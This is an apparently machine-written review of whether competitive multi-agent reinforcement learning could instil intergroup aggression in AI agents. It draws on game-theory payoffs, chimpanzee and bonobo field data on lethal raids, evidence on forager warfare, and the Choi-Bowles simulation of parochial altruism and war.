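# Do competitive training environments breed intergroup aggression in learning agents?

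## The question and the terms it needs

Intergroup aggression is harm that members of one group do to members of another. Both humans and chimpanzees do this, and biologists dispute whether natural selection favoured it in either species. A similar question arises for learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they receive. Developers often train these agents against rivals, which might make them hostile to outsiders in general or only make them good at winning.

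Hammond, Chan and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that evolution plausibly selected for several conflict-prone dispositions in humans, including aggression, vengefulness and spitefulness towards out-groups (groups one does not belong to). They suggest that machine-learning systems trained in competitive settings with other agents could acquire the same traits. For example, developers might select systems by how well they do compared with others, so that one agent's loss becomes another's gain. The agents' objectives might also be opposed from the start, as when several agents are each assigned to control the same limited resource.

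The claim about humans and the claim about machines could each be true without the other. Even if violence between groups of apes is a by-product of something else, agents might still learn to attack because attacking increases their reward. Selection might also have shaped human hostility through kinship, reproduction and life in a lasting group, which an ordinary training run lacks.

A disposition here means a tendency that persists across situations, including those where it no longer benefits the agent. An agent with a spiteful disposition, for example, would act spitefully across different tasks. Hammond and colleagues describe dispositions as traits that can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal but still affect how it pursues that goal, though they warn against treating machines as too human.

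They also separate selection pressure from competitive pressure. Selection pressure is whatever makes some traits spread or persist more than others, through reproduction or training. Competitive pressure comes from rivals and can act on a system that never changes. A bidding program with fixed rules faces competitive pressure in every auction, but losing doesn't change it. A robot that learns to walk alone in an empty room is under selection pressure but has no rivals. The hypothesis requires both rivals and a process that changes agents according to how they fare among those rivals.

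That process can work on one agent or on a whole population. Most of today's powerful systems get their behaviour from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numerical weights in the direction that improves its score. Hammond and colleagues liken this to the growth of a single organism. They consider the choices by which developers, users and regulators copy, drop or ban whole systems closer to natural selection. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, draw the same parallel for training methods with two nested loops, in which the inner loop learns and the outer loop tunes how it learns. An agent with only the inner loop has no parents or kin, so it must have learned any aggression it shows in its own lifetime.

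### How an agent learns among other agents

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the part of a map around it, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learners into one environment, so each agent's reward also depends on what the others do.

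Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent tries to maximise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set γ to 0.99 by default in their experiments. At that value a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one; at 0.9 it would be worth almost nothing. The setting matters for aggression because knocking out a rival rarely earns anything on the spot. The benefit comes afterwards, in whatever the attacker can collect undisturbed.

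Their agents learn by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward that will follow if they take action a in situation s. Experience corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and "max" picks the best action a′ available there. The bracket measures how far the outcome was above or below the old estimate, and α sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once. The agents start by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to a tenth during training, so a first attack can happen by chance. If more reward tends to follow, the estimate for attacking rises and the agent attacks again.

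The formula has no term for other agents. Each of these learners treats its rival as part of the environment, a part that keeps changing because the rival is learning too. A learner starts with no concept of an enemy, an ally or a group, so anything resembling one must develop from its observations and rewards.

Learning agents often compete against copies of themselves. In self-play, a single policy chooses the moves for both sides. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how to do this in symmetric two-player games: swap the players' places in the description of the state, and the same policy can act for either. AlphaZero, a program for games such as chess and Go, reached superhuman strength this way. Those games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In zero-sum games with no hidden information, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium,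 a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In other games, it can cycle and produce policies that an opponent easily exploits. Because attacker and victim share one policy, self-play alone creates no lasting out-group, so an experimenter who wants one has to add teams or visible markings.

Language-model agents act through a model that first learned from human text, so their aggression may come from that text rather than from any competition they went through. Hammond and colleagues list human data as a separate source of unwanted dispositions, including vengefulness and the habit of mistaking an interaction for a zero-sum one.

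### Payoffs, greed and fear

Most real interactions are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which all do better by cooperating but each has a motive to defect. The simplest kind has two players, two actions and four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call such a game a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

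- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even mix of exploiting and being the sucker.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Three classic games differ only in the last condition. The tables use numbers from Leibo and colleagues and show the payoff to the player who chooses the row. The games are symmetric, so the other player faces the same table.

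| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does: 4 against 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 against 0 if not. Both greed and fear are therefore present. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the partner has no reason to defect, since cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 3, so fear is the only motive for defecting. Chicken has greed without fear. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) illustrates it with two cars that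 reach a crossing from different roads. Each does best by going while the other stops, but if both go they crash. Reassurance that the other player will cooperate therefore leads a hunter to cooperate but gives a driver a reason to go.

"Greed" and "fear" describe payoffs and imply nothing about feelings. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states this explicitly and uses the words only for the differences T − R and P − S. These differences need not be equal for both sides. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the conditions separately for each player, which allows for rivals with unequal stakes.

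A joint attack needs at least three participants, two attackers and a victim, so the two-player tables cannot represent it. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for learning agents, uses definitions of greed and fear that cover more than two players. Fear is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed is present if they earn more when many others cooperate.

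Researchers disagree about which of these games best resembles the human past. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that human cooperation grew out of foraging that resembled a Stag Hunt, with people helping the partners they would need again. They contrast the Stag Hunt with social dilemmas, although it meets the conditions for a social dilemma given above.

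An agent can defect without attacking anyone. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare leaves his partner hungry but does not touch him. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" even more broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been better for someone and worse for nobody. This includes war, lawsuits and overfishing. An experiment can therefore show agents in conflict, in this sense, without showing any aggression.

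### Three meanings of competition

Researchers call an environment competitive when its resources are scarce, its rewards are zero-sum, or someone scores the agents against each other. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Scarcity means that what one agent takes, another cannot have. For example, two agents might share an orchard where apples grow back slowly, with each rewarded only for the number it picks, regardless of the other's total. They compete, but the game is not zero-sum, because if they spend their time fighting, both pick fewer apples. Hammond and colleagues give a limited resource as their example of opposed objectives, but it makes the objectives fully opposed only if the amount to be shared stays the same whatever the agents do.

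A zero-sum game needs no scarce resource. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a point from the other if the faces match and loses a point if they differ. Nothing runs out, and the game can be repeated forever without anyone ranking the players. A zero-sum game also cannot be a social dilemma, which requires the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) to exceed the payoff for mutual defection (P). If the game is symmetric, both players receive the same payoff in each case, and equal payoffs that add up to zero must both be zero, so R equals P. An agent that always fights in such a game is therefore not rejecting an outcome that would be better for both players.

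Relative scoring means rewarding or selecting an agent according to how well it does compared with others. Suppose the two apple-pickers work in separate orchards where fruit never runs out. Neither can take anything from the other, and each learns only from its own count. Afterwards the developer keeps the one with the higher count and deletes the other, so places in the next round are scarce even though fruit is not.

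Relative scoring affects aggression once agents can reach each other. Suppose an attack leaves the attacker with one fewer apple and the victim with three fewer. If the attacker's reward is its own apples, the attack lowers that reward by one. If the reward is its own apples minus the victim's, the attack raises it by two, even when apples are plentiful. An observer counting apples would call this spite, meaning harm to another at a loss to oneself, but the attack increases the reward the agent learns from. It is a separate question whether such training also leaves the agent with spite as a preference, so that it values another's loss for its own sake.

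If two agents are each scored on their own result minus their rival's, any game becomes zero-sum, because (a − b) + (b − a) = 0. With three or more agents, each scored on its own result minus the average of the others', the scores still add up to zero, but two agents can both gain by lowering a third's result. They therefore have a reason to combine against the third, which is absent when there are only two agents.

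### Four tests

Four questions sort the evidence, whether it concerns apes, people or programs:

1. Does harm occur?
2. Is the harm joint?
3. Do the attackers choose the victim by its group?
4. Does the harm persist when it stops paying?

In a variant of the orchard with scarce apples, each of the two agents has a beam that puts the other out of action for a while. One agent learns to fire whenever apples run short and to leave its rival alone when they are plentiful. This is harm, but it is not joint, because there is only one attacker, and group membership plays no part, because there is only one possible victim. The harm also stops when it is no longer useful. Leibo and colleagues built a similar game, Gathering, in which a hit earns no reward, so the apples are the only motive to fire.

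The other tests need more care than the first. Two agents may fire at the same victim only because both are near it, so calling an attack joint requires some evidence that each agent's behaviour depends on the other's. In team games, it is hard to tell whether agents choose victims by group, because if the rules reward only hits on the other team, the designer has already made that choice. Better evidence comes from settings where an agent could gain as much reward by attacking its own side. Even there, agents may treat their own group better than outsiders (in-group favouritism) without being willing to harm individuals because they belong to another group (out-group hostility).

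Coalitional violence is physical attack by several individuals together. It passes the first two tests, and it passes the third when the attackers choose their victim for belonging to another group. The spitefulness towards out-groups that Hammond and colleagues describe need not be joint, since a lone agent could have it. But because it is a disposition, it has to pass the fourth test.

Testing whether aggression persists requires moving an agent that learned to attack into conditions where attacking brings no benefit. Training a new agent where resources are plentiful and finding it peaceful doesn't show whether aggression learned under scarcity would persist. If the transferred agent's weights are frozen, its continued attacks aren't enough to show persistence either, because it cannot learn to stop. Harm that continues after further training is stronger evidence. In February 2025, Hammond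 and colleagues asked whether agents that learn from relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents that learn from their own results, and whether such effects last through later training or carry over to unfamiliar tasks. They described these questions as largely unanswered.

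## Is killing between groups an evolved strategy? Evidence from apes and people

Chimpanzee communities split into small parties during the day and meet again later. Males stay in their birth community for life, while most females move to another when they mature. Parties made up mostly of males patrol their territory's borders, and researchers at most long-term study sites have recorded chimpanzees killing members of neighbouring communities.

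The primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed the best-known evolutionary explanation in 1999. Under his imbalance-of-power hypothesis, coalitions kill neighbours when the groups are hostile to each other and one party outnumbers its victims by enough to attack at almost no risk. Natural selection would then favour animals that kill rivals whenever the risk is low. The attackers need not be fighting over a particular fruit tree, because each death weakens the neighbouring community in later contests over land, food and mates.

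Low risk matters because everyone in the attackers' community can benefit, including males who stayed away, while only the attackers can get hurt. In an even fight, a male would often do better to let others take the risk. When eight attack one, each attacker faces so little danger that a modest share of the gain may outweigh it. The hypothesis therefore does not require the self-sacrifice found in models of parochial altruism, in which individuals make themselves worse off to help their own group and harm outsiders.

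In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) tested this kind of explanation on records from most of the long-term field sites. (*Pan* is the genus that contains chimpanzees and bonobos.) Their data cover 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and four bonobo communities, observed for a combined 92 years. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. The main analysis uses the 99 observed and inferred cases.

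Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 cases (63 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 66 per cent), the victim came from another community. That share is high considering how seldom neighbours meet. Chimpanzees could attack members of their own community on any day, but at Kanyawara in Uganda observers recorded encounters with other communities on only 1.9 per cent of the days they followed the animals. In the 30 attacks between communities where researchers knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of eight to one. Many victims were infants. Attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and left her alive, although they seemed able to kill her too.

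The eight-to-one figure describes only killings. Chimpanzees who met their neighbours in equal numbers may have attacked without killing anyone, so we can't tell from the ratio alone whether they hold back until they outnumber their opponents. The ratio does fit the claim that killing is usually safe for the killers. These cases pass the tests for harm and for joint harm. They nearly pass the test for choosing victims by group, but a neighbour is usually also a stranger and not a close relative, and either could be the reason for the attack.

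### Did people cause the killing?

The main rival explanation is that chimpanzees kill because humans have disturbed their lives. Margaret Power first suggested it, and the anthropologist Brian Ferguson has become its leading defender. In *Born to Live*, Ferguson accepts that chimpanzee groups fight over food, but rejects the claim that males will kill rivals whenever they can do so safely, even with nothing immediate at stake. He argues that deadly conflict follows when people intensify competition for food or disrupt the animals in other ways.

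The two sides partly agree. *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, the 2014 survey team's reply in Scientific American, accepts that people can increase competition, for instance by adding a rich, concentrated food source or by removing fruit trees, but denies that this is the main cause of the violence. In *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”*, also in Scientific American, Ferguson concedes that fighting over resources is adaptive in a loose sense. The two sides still disagree about whether selection produced a specific readiness to kill outsiders or whether more general aggression turns lethal under unusual pressure.

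Wilson and colleagues compared three measures of human impact with three variables suggested by the adaptive hypothesis as predictors of killing. The human-impact measures were whether people had fed the community, how large the protected area was, and how disturbed the site's directors judged it to be. The adaptive variables were the number of adult males, population density, and whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western. The best of 16 statistical models used only the number of males and population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model with all three human-impact measures. Killings were most frequent at Ngogo, a relatively undisturbed site in Uganda where nobody had fed the animals, and there were none at Bossou, the site that people had altered most.

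The results for individual variables are less stable. Without Ngogo, which had unusually many males and killings, only density remained clearly linked to killing. When suspected cases or bonobos were included, only the number of males did. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* (Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Rekambo community at Loango, Gabon, killed 0.8 neighbours a year, a rate second only to Ngogo's 1.38. Yet Rekambo had just seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre, compared with 4.5 at Ngogo. These findings weaken the case that the number of males and density are the right predictors, but the human-impact measures had no clear effect in any version of the analysis.

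Ferguson's objection is partly about method. His *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023) goes through the reported killings one by one and sets each in its local history. This approach could catch a short disruption before a burst of violence that a single disturbance score for the whole site would miss. But few forests in Africa have escaped human influence, so a historian who starts from a killing will often find some disturbance before it. To show that disturbance causes killing, one would also have to count the disturbances after which nobody died.

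### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained

An evolved strategy should leave its users with more surviving offspring, at least under the conditions in which it evolved. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, looked for such a benefit at Ngogo. Between 1998 and 2008, the community killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area north-east of its territory. In 2009 it moved into that area, expanding its territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent.

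The researchers compared the three years before the expansion with three years after it. They started the second period in February 2010, eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land, because a chimpanzee pregnancy lasts eight months.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births in three years | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring reaching age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

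More females of breeding age could explain some of the extra births, so Wood and colleagues also estimated each female's chance of giving birth in a given year. That chance rose by a factor of 2.3 (95 per cent credible interval 1.3 to 4.0). The risk of infant death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 21.5, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

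The researchers then considered other explanations for the rise in births. A female who loses an infant becomes fertile again sooner, so higher infant mortality can raise the birth rate, but fewer infants died after the expansion, which should have lowered it. An increase in fruit was a more plausible explanation, because the supply at Ngogo had been growing over the long term. They compared the share of trees in fruit in the 36 months before and after the expansion and found no increase. If anything, fruit became slightly scarcer. A general increase in food is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the share of trees in fruit doesn't measure how much each tree bore or what else the chimpanzees ate.

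All of this evidence comes from one community that expanded once. The intervals cover only uncertainty about births and deaths within that community, not the effects of anything else that changed around 2009. A neighbouring community that neither killed nor expanded in those years would have served as a control. If infants there had also begun to survive better, the cause would probably have been something regional, such as less disease. The years before the expansion may also have been unusually bad, in which case infant mortality could have fallen from 41 per cent towards normal without any new land.

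The comparison also cannot show which of the possible benefits of killing mattered. Wood and colleagues propose that mothers may have eaten better on a larger territory, and that infants may have been safer because the neighbours who might have killed them were fewer and weaker. They point out that males shared in the gain, since males of the community had fathered all the Ngogo offspring, but they do not compare males who joined the attacks with males who stayed behind. The study makes it plausible that killing neighbours brings a reproductive benefit, and it links killing, land and reproduction in a way that earlier work had not, but a benefit in 2010 is only indirect evidence of how the behaviour evolved.

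### A community divides

By 2015 the Ngogo chimpanzee community had about 200 members and was the largest known. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, used 30 years of observations to trace how it then split. For two decades its members had moved often between loose clusters. According to ScienceBlog's article on the study, *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence*, about 29 per cent of individuals changed cluster from one year to the next, and 44 per cent of infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters.

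Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014. In June 2015, when the western and central clusters met, the western chimpanzees ran and the central ones chased them. The two clusters then avoided each other for six weeks. A new alpha male took over that year, and in 2017 a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees, some of whom still had ties to both sides. By 2018 there were two separate groups. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, the western group had 83 members and the central group 107.

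Over the next seven years, Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants from the Central group. The toll may be higher, since Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness. Sandel told Live Science, in *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, that attacks continued in 2025 and 2026.

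The smaller group was the aggressor, and the gap in numbers was wider among males than between the groups as a whole. Uganda's broadcaster UBC reports ten Western males aged 12 or over and 30 Central ones. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis can accommodate this because it concerns the size of the parties that meet, whereas an explanation based on total numbers would predict attacks by the Central group. A group that travels together can outnumber isolated members of a larger group that is spread out. *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* (Larson, 2026) describes the death of Basie, a Central male, in 2019. A patrol of about 13 Western adults arrived towards dusk, three surrounded him in a tree, and ten attacked him on the ground when he jumped down. Sandel's team suggests that long-standing bonds among the Western males made them more cohesive, which fits this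 account but is hard to test with only two groups to compare.

Scarcity is harder to assess. Ngogo's forest, in Kibale National Park, is a rich habitat, and the primatologist Liran Samuni told Live Science that this community was among the most violent towards its neighbours even before the split. But even a rich forest can have too little food for 200 chimpanzees. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up* (2026), the primatologist Miquel Llorente argues that the disadvantages of living in such a large group may have come to outweigh the advantages, and that the study does not address this possibility. If he is right, the community's earlier conquest may have helped cause the later war, because the community grew after taking its neighbours' land.

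Human disturbance is a weaker explanation for Ngogo, where nobody fed the chimpanzees, than for the only earlier suspected case, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where researchers had fed them. It may still have played a part, because the human-impact hypothesis includes diseases that people introduce. If the 2017 epidemic came from humans, people may have helped to end the last ties between the two groups, although they had started to separate two years earlier.

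The split is also evidence about how chimpanzees choose their victims. The attackers had fed, groomed and patrolled with the animals they later killed. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that former companions became targets "on the basis of their new group membership". These killings are stronger evidence of choice by group than attacks on unfamiliar neighbours, but they are not conclusive. All friendly ties across the divide had ended by 2018, so a chimpanzee that attacks anyone it no longer grooms would pick the same victims as one that has a notion of "their group".

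Sandel and colleagues argue that shifting relationships can create new group identities and lead to lethal hostility without the cultural markers that many scholars consider necessary for human warfare. This is right for chimpanzees, which have no religion, ethnicity or ideology. Sandel also suggests that such markers might be secondary in humans, but that doesn't follow from one split among apes. Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis takes hostility between groups as its starting condition. The Ngogo study adds what was missing, because researchers there could watch the hostility develop.

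### Bonobos and peaceful neighbours

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they complicate any argument from ape ancestry. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested their reputation for gentleness. Observers followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo for 2,047 hours and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe for 7,309 hours, recording every chase, charge and blow. Aggressive acts were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, and 3.0 times as frequent counting only those with physical contact.

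Male chimpanzees acted in coalitions in 13.2 per cent of the cases in which they were the aggressors, compared with 1.0 per cent for male bonobos. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that coalitions make any single fight more dangerous, because an opponent can call on allies, and that this may lead male chimpanzees to start fewer fights. Fights within the group also weaken the cooperation that males depend on against neighbouring groups. A species can be quick to fight but rarely fight in groups, or the reverse, so how often individuals attack each other is a poor guide to whether they will attack jointly.

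Bonobo males do not band together against outsiders either. Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, found that males joined 22.8 per cent of the coalitional attacks they could have joined when no other group was present, but only 4 per cent when another group was there. Females joined at about the same rate in both situations.

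Researchers have not confirmed any deliberate killing between bonobo groups. Wilson and colleagues' survey contains one suspected killing by bonobos and 152 killings by chimpanzees. The closest case since then happened at Kokolopori in August 2024. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one community chased and attacked a female from another in a fruiting tree. Fifteen minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the victim's 52-day-old infant. An adolescent handled the infant roughly and dropped her. An adult female then carried her and tried to nurse her, but she died the next day. The researchers regard the death as a by-product of the attack, since none of the bonobos had targeted the infant. Bonobos can evidently attack an outsider together, but this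 case looks quite different from a chimpanzee raid.

Other primates also have peaceful relations with their neighbours. Grueter and Pozzi (2025), in *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, found reports of tolerant or friendly encounters between groups in 68 primate species. Such encounters are the norm in 22 of them. Even chimpanzees are among the 68, mainly because females sometimes visit neighbouring communities without trouble. The true number may be higher, since observers notice a fight more easily than two groups feeding quietly in the same tree.

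Grueter and Pozzi sort the causes of peace into three kinds. Facilitators reduce what groups stand to lose by meeting, as when food is spread so that no group could defend it. Drivers are positive benefits, such as mates from outside the group, access to a neighbour's food and joint defence against predators or rivals. Stabilisers keep peaceful relations going, and they name two, kinship and familiarity. They expect peace to be most common and most stable where all three kinds are present. Neither stabiliser prevented the killing at Ngogo, although the Western and Central chimpanzees had known each other for years and many infants had parents from both clusters.

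Relations between groups also vary within a species. Bonobos at Kokolopori and Wamba get on with their neighbours more often than those at LuiKotale and Lomako, so local conditions must account for some of how peaceful a group is.

### Changing the food and watching what people do

Nobody can rearrange the food in a forest to see whether chimpanzees become more peaceful, so Wilson, Brosnan and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent differences in a virtual world model of ape societies*, had people forage in a virtual forest. The 96 participants, all students at Chapman University in California, played in eight sessions of 12. Each controlled a figure that collected food and exchanged a beneficial contact with others, which represented grooming. Participants received cash for their points. A session lasted 35 virtual days of 90 seconds each.

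The two foods were fruit, which was valuable and grew on trees in the north and south, and grass, which never ran out but took longer to eat. In the chimpanzee-like condition there were 120 pieces of fruit a day, and grazing the equivalent of one piece took ten times as long as eating the fruit. In the bonobo-like condition there were only 40 pieces, but grazing was three times as fast as in the other condition, so the total food available was about the same. Participants earned nearly the same in both conditions, about $16 on average.

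Each day a computer-controlled outsider, which the instructions called a pirate, came to one of the trees and ate fruit. A participant who attacked it alone lost ten points. Two attackers could drive it off for the day, and three could kill it, in both cases without losing points. There were three pirates, so a group could get rid of them permanently. Participants had to discover the advantage of numbers from messages that appeared after an attack.

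Participants attacked 146 times in the chimpanzee-like condition and 56 times in the bonobo-like condition, and every chimpanzee-like session had more attacks than any bonobo-like one. The difference grew with experience. Attacks in the chimpanzee-like condition hardly declined, from 76 in the first half to 70 in the second, although two of the four groups had killed all three pirates. Attacks in the bonobo-like condition fell from 43 to 13, and none of those 13 was a joint attack. Participants in the bonobo-like condition also gathered in larger groups at night, although this earned them no extra points.

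Scarcity of fruit alone can't explain this. A pirate ate a piece of fruit about every four seconds, or at most 19 pieces in the 75 seconds of daylight each day. That was up to a sixth of the fruit in the chimpanzee-like condition but nearly half of it in the bonobo-like one, where people attacked less. In the bonobo-like condition, grass was a good substitute for fruit, so people who could live on it lost little to a pirate who ate only fruit.

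The experiment supports the idea that the distribution of food can by itself make joint attacks on an outsider more or less likely. It can't show that food produced the difference between the two ape species. The participants were humans, with human ideas about pirates, and the outsider had no companions who could retaliate. The outsider was also the only available target, so participants never had to choose between attacking an outsider and attacking one of their own. They mostly stopped attacking when it no longer benefited them, which fits a flexible strategy better than a fixed hatred of outsiders.

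### War among foragers

Selection could have acted on killing between human groups only if it happened often enough during the long period when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* cites figures that put the rates of such killing at similar levels in chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers. According to the paper, this similarity could come from a common ancestor or could have evolved separately in each species. The bonobo evidence makes common ancestry harder to establish as the explanation, because an ancestor shared by all three species could have resembled either chimpanzees or bonobos.

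Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg argued in 2013 that war was rare among mobile foragers. They examined 148 killings in 21 such societies and found that in more than half, the killer acted alone. Almost two-thirds were accidents, executions within the group, or the result of family disputes or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. They classed most of the killings as homicide rather than war. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky draws a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Chimp Guy Knocks Baboon Guy's Upbeat View of Human War*, adding that the earliest unambiguous sign of collective violence, a mass grave, is at most 14,000 years old.

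The anthropologist Luke Glowacki, by contrast, argues that groups were cooperating with each other at least 300,000 years ago, but that the conditions for lasting peace emerged only in the past 100,000 years. In his view, intermittent violence between groups continued alongside cooperation, and both affected human evolution. Bruce Knauft proposed in 1991 that killing between groups was common in the ancestor humans share with chimpanzees, rare for most of the history of *Homo sapiens*, and common again in complex societies before the first states.

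Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Fry and Söderberg's figures give the share of killings that were warlike, whereas selection depends on how many people died in attacks by other groups and what the attackers gained. Selection could therefore favour such attacks even if they caused only a minority of killings. The evidence is also limited. Ethnographers mostly described foragers who already had farmers, traders or colonial governments as neighbours, and these neighbours can suppress raiding or provoke it. The archaeological record goes back further but is sparse, because an ambush that kills a few people rarely leaves graves recognisable as evidence of war. Foragers seem to have been capable of coalitional killing and to have sometimes practised it, but how often they did so in the distant past is unknown.

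There is better evidence that hostility to neighbours was never the only option. Grueter (2026), in *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, collects cases in which human groups gained from friendly ties with outsiders, and cites long-distance transport of raw materials as a sign of exchange networks at least 300,000 years old. Among traditional societies, communities that trade food with each other tend to have less conflict. Marriage between groups is a less reliable safeguard, and some societies fight mainly the groups they marry into. Shortage can push groups toward cooperation or conflict. In dry years in the Kalahari, several !Kung camps would join to share a water hole, whereas among Turkana herders in East Africa, truces that opened pasture and water to both sides were usually brief.

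## Models in which altruism and hostility to outsiders evolve together

Under the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, selection can favour killing neighbours because the attackers run almost no risk. Human fighting can be far more dangerous. Foragers have sometimes fought pitched battles, including one in Australia with about 700 combatants. Because the whole group shares the benefits, selection should normally remove the tendency to take such risks.

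*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) proposes a way for altruism to survive. A trait can leave its carriers worse off than their group-mates and still spread if groups with many carriers replace groups with few. This is an example of multilevel selection, in which selection acts within and between groups at the same time. Darwin had already suggested that war could favour self-sacrifice. Earlier models assumed that groups fought, but Choi and Bowles let the frequency of war evolve along with altruism and hostility to outsiders.

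### How the simulation works

Each simulated person inherits two traits. One determines whether they make sacrifices to help their own group (altruist or non-altruist), and the other whether they are hostile to other groups (parochial or tolerant). Of the four resulting types, only parochial altruists fight, because fighting requires both hostility to outsiders and a willingness to risk one's life for the group.

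Both traits put individuals at a disadvantage in peacetime. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so helping leaves the altruist about 0.009 worse off, whatever the others do. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all of them are tolerant, while parochial people gain nothing. Selection within groups therefore works against both traits.

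The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant non-altruists. As Choi and Bowles (2007) set out in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, each of its 50,000 generations then goes through these steps:

1. Groups meet in pairs. A meeting is hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability Δ, the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists.
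3. The group with more parochial altruists wins with probability ½ + ½Δ. Otherwise the war is a draw, so the weaker group never wins.
4. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. If one group loses, each of its survivors, fighter or not, then dies with probability 2.5 × Δ.
5. Children of the winning group take the places of the dead in both groups.
6. Within each group, people become parents in proportion to their payoffs. A child takes each trait from either parent at random, and occasionally a mutation changes a trait.
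7. A quarter of each group's members move to other groups at random.

Because a child can inherit altruism from one parent and tolerance from the other, nothing in the inheritance itself ties altruism to hostility.

### One encounter worked through

Suppose half the members of group A are tolerant and half are parochial altruists, while group B is 80 per cent tolerant and 20 per cent parochial altruist. The chance of a peaceful meeting is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the chance of a hostile one is 0.6. The difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is the chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war. The overall chance of war is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

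If war occurs, A wins with probability ½ + 0.15 = 0.65 and draws with probability 0.35. The fighting kills about two of A's 13 fighters and one of B's five. If A wins, each survivor in B dies with probability 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, which kills about 19 more people. Children from A replace them, and B usually ends up with more parochial altruists than before.

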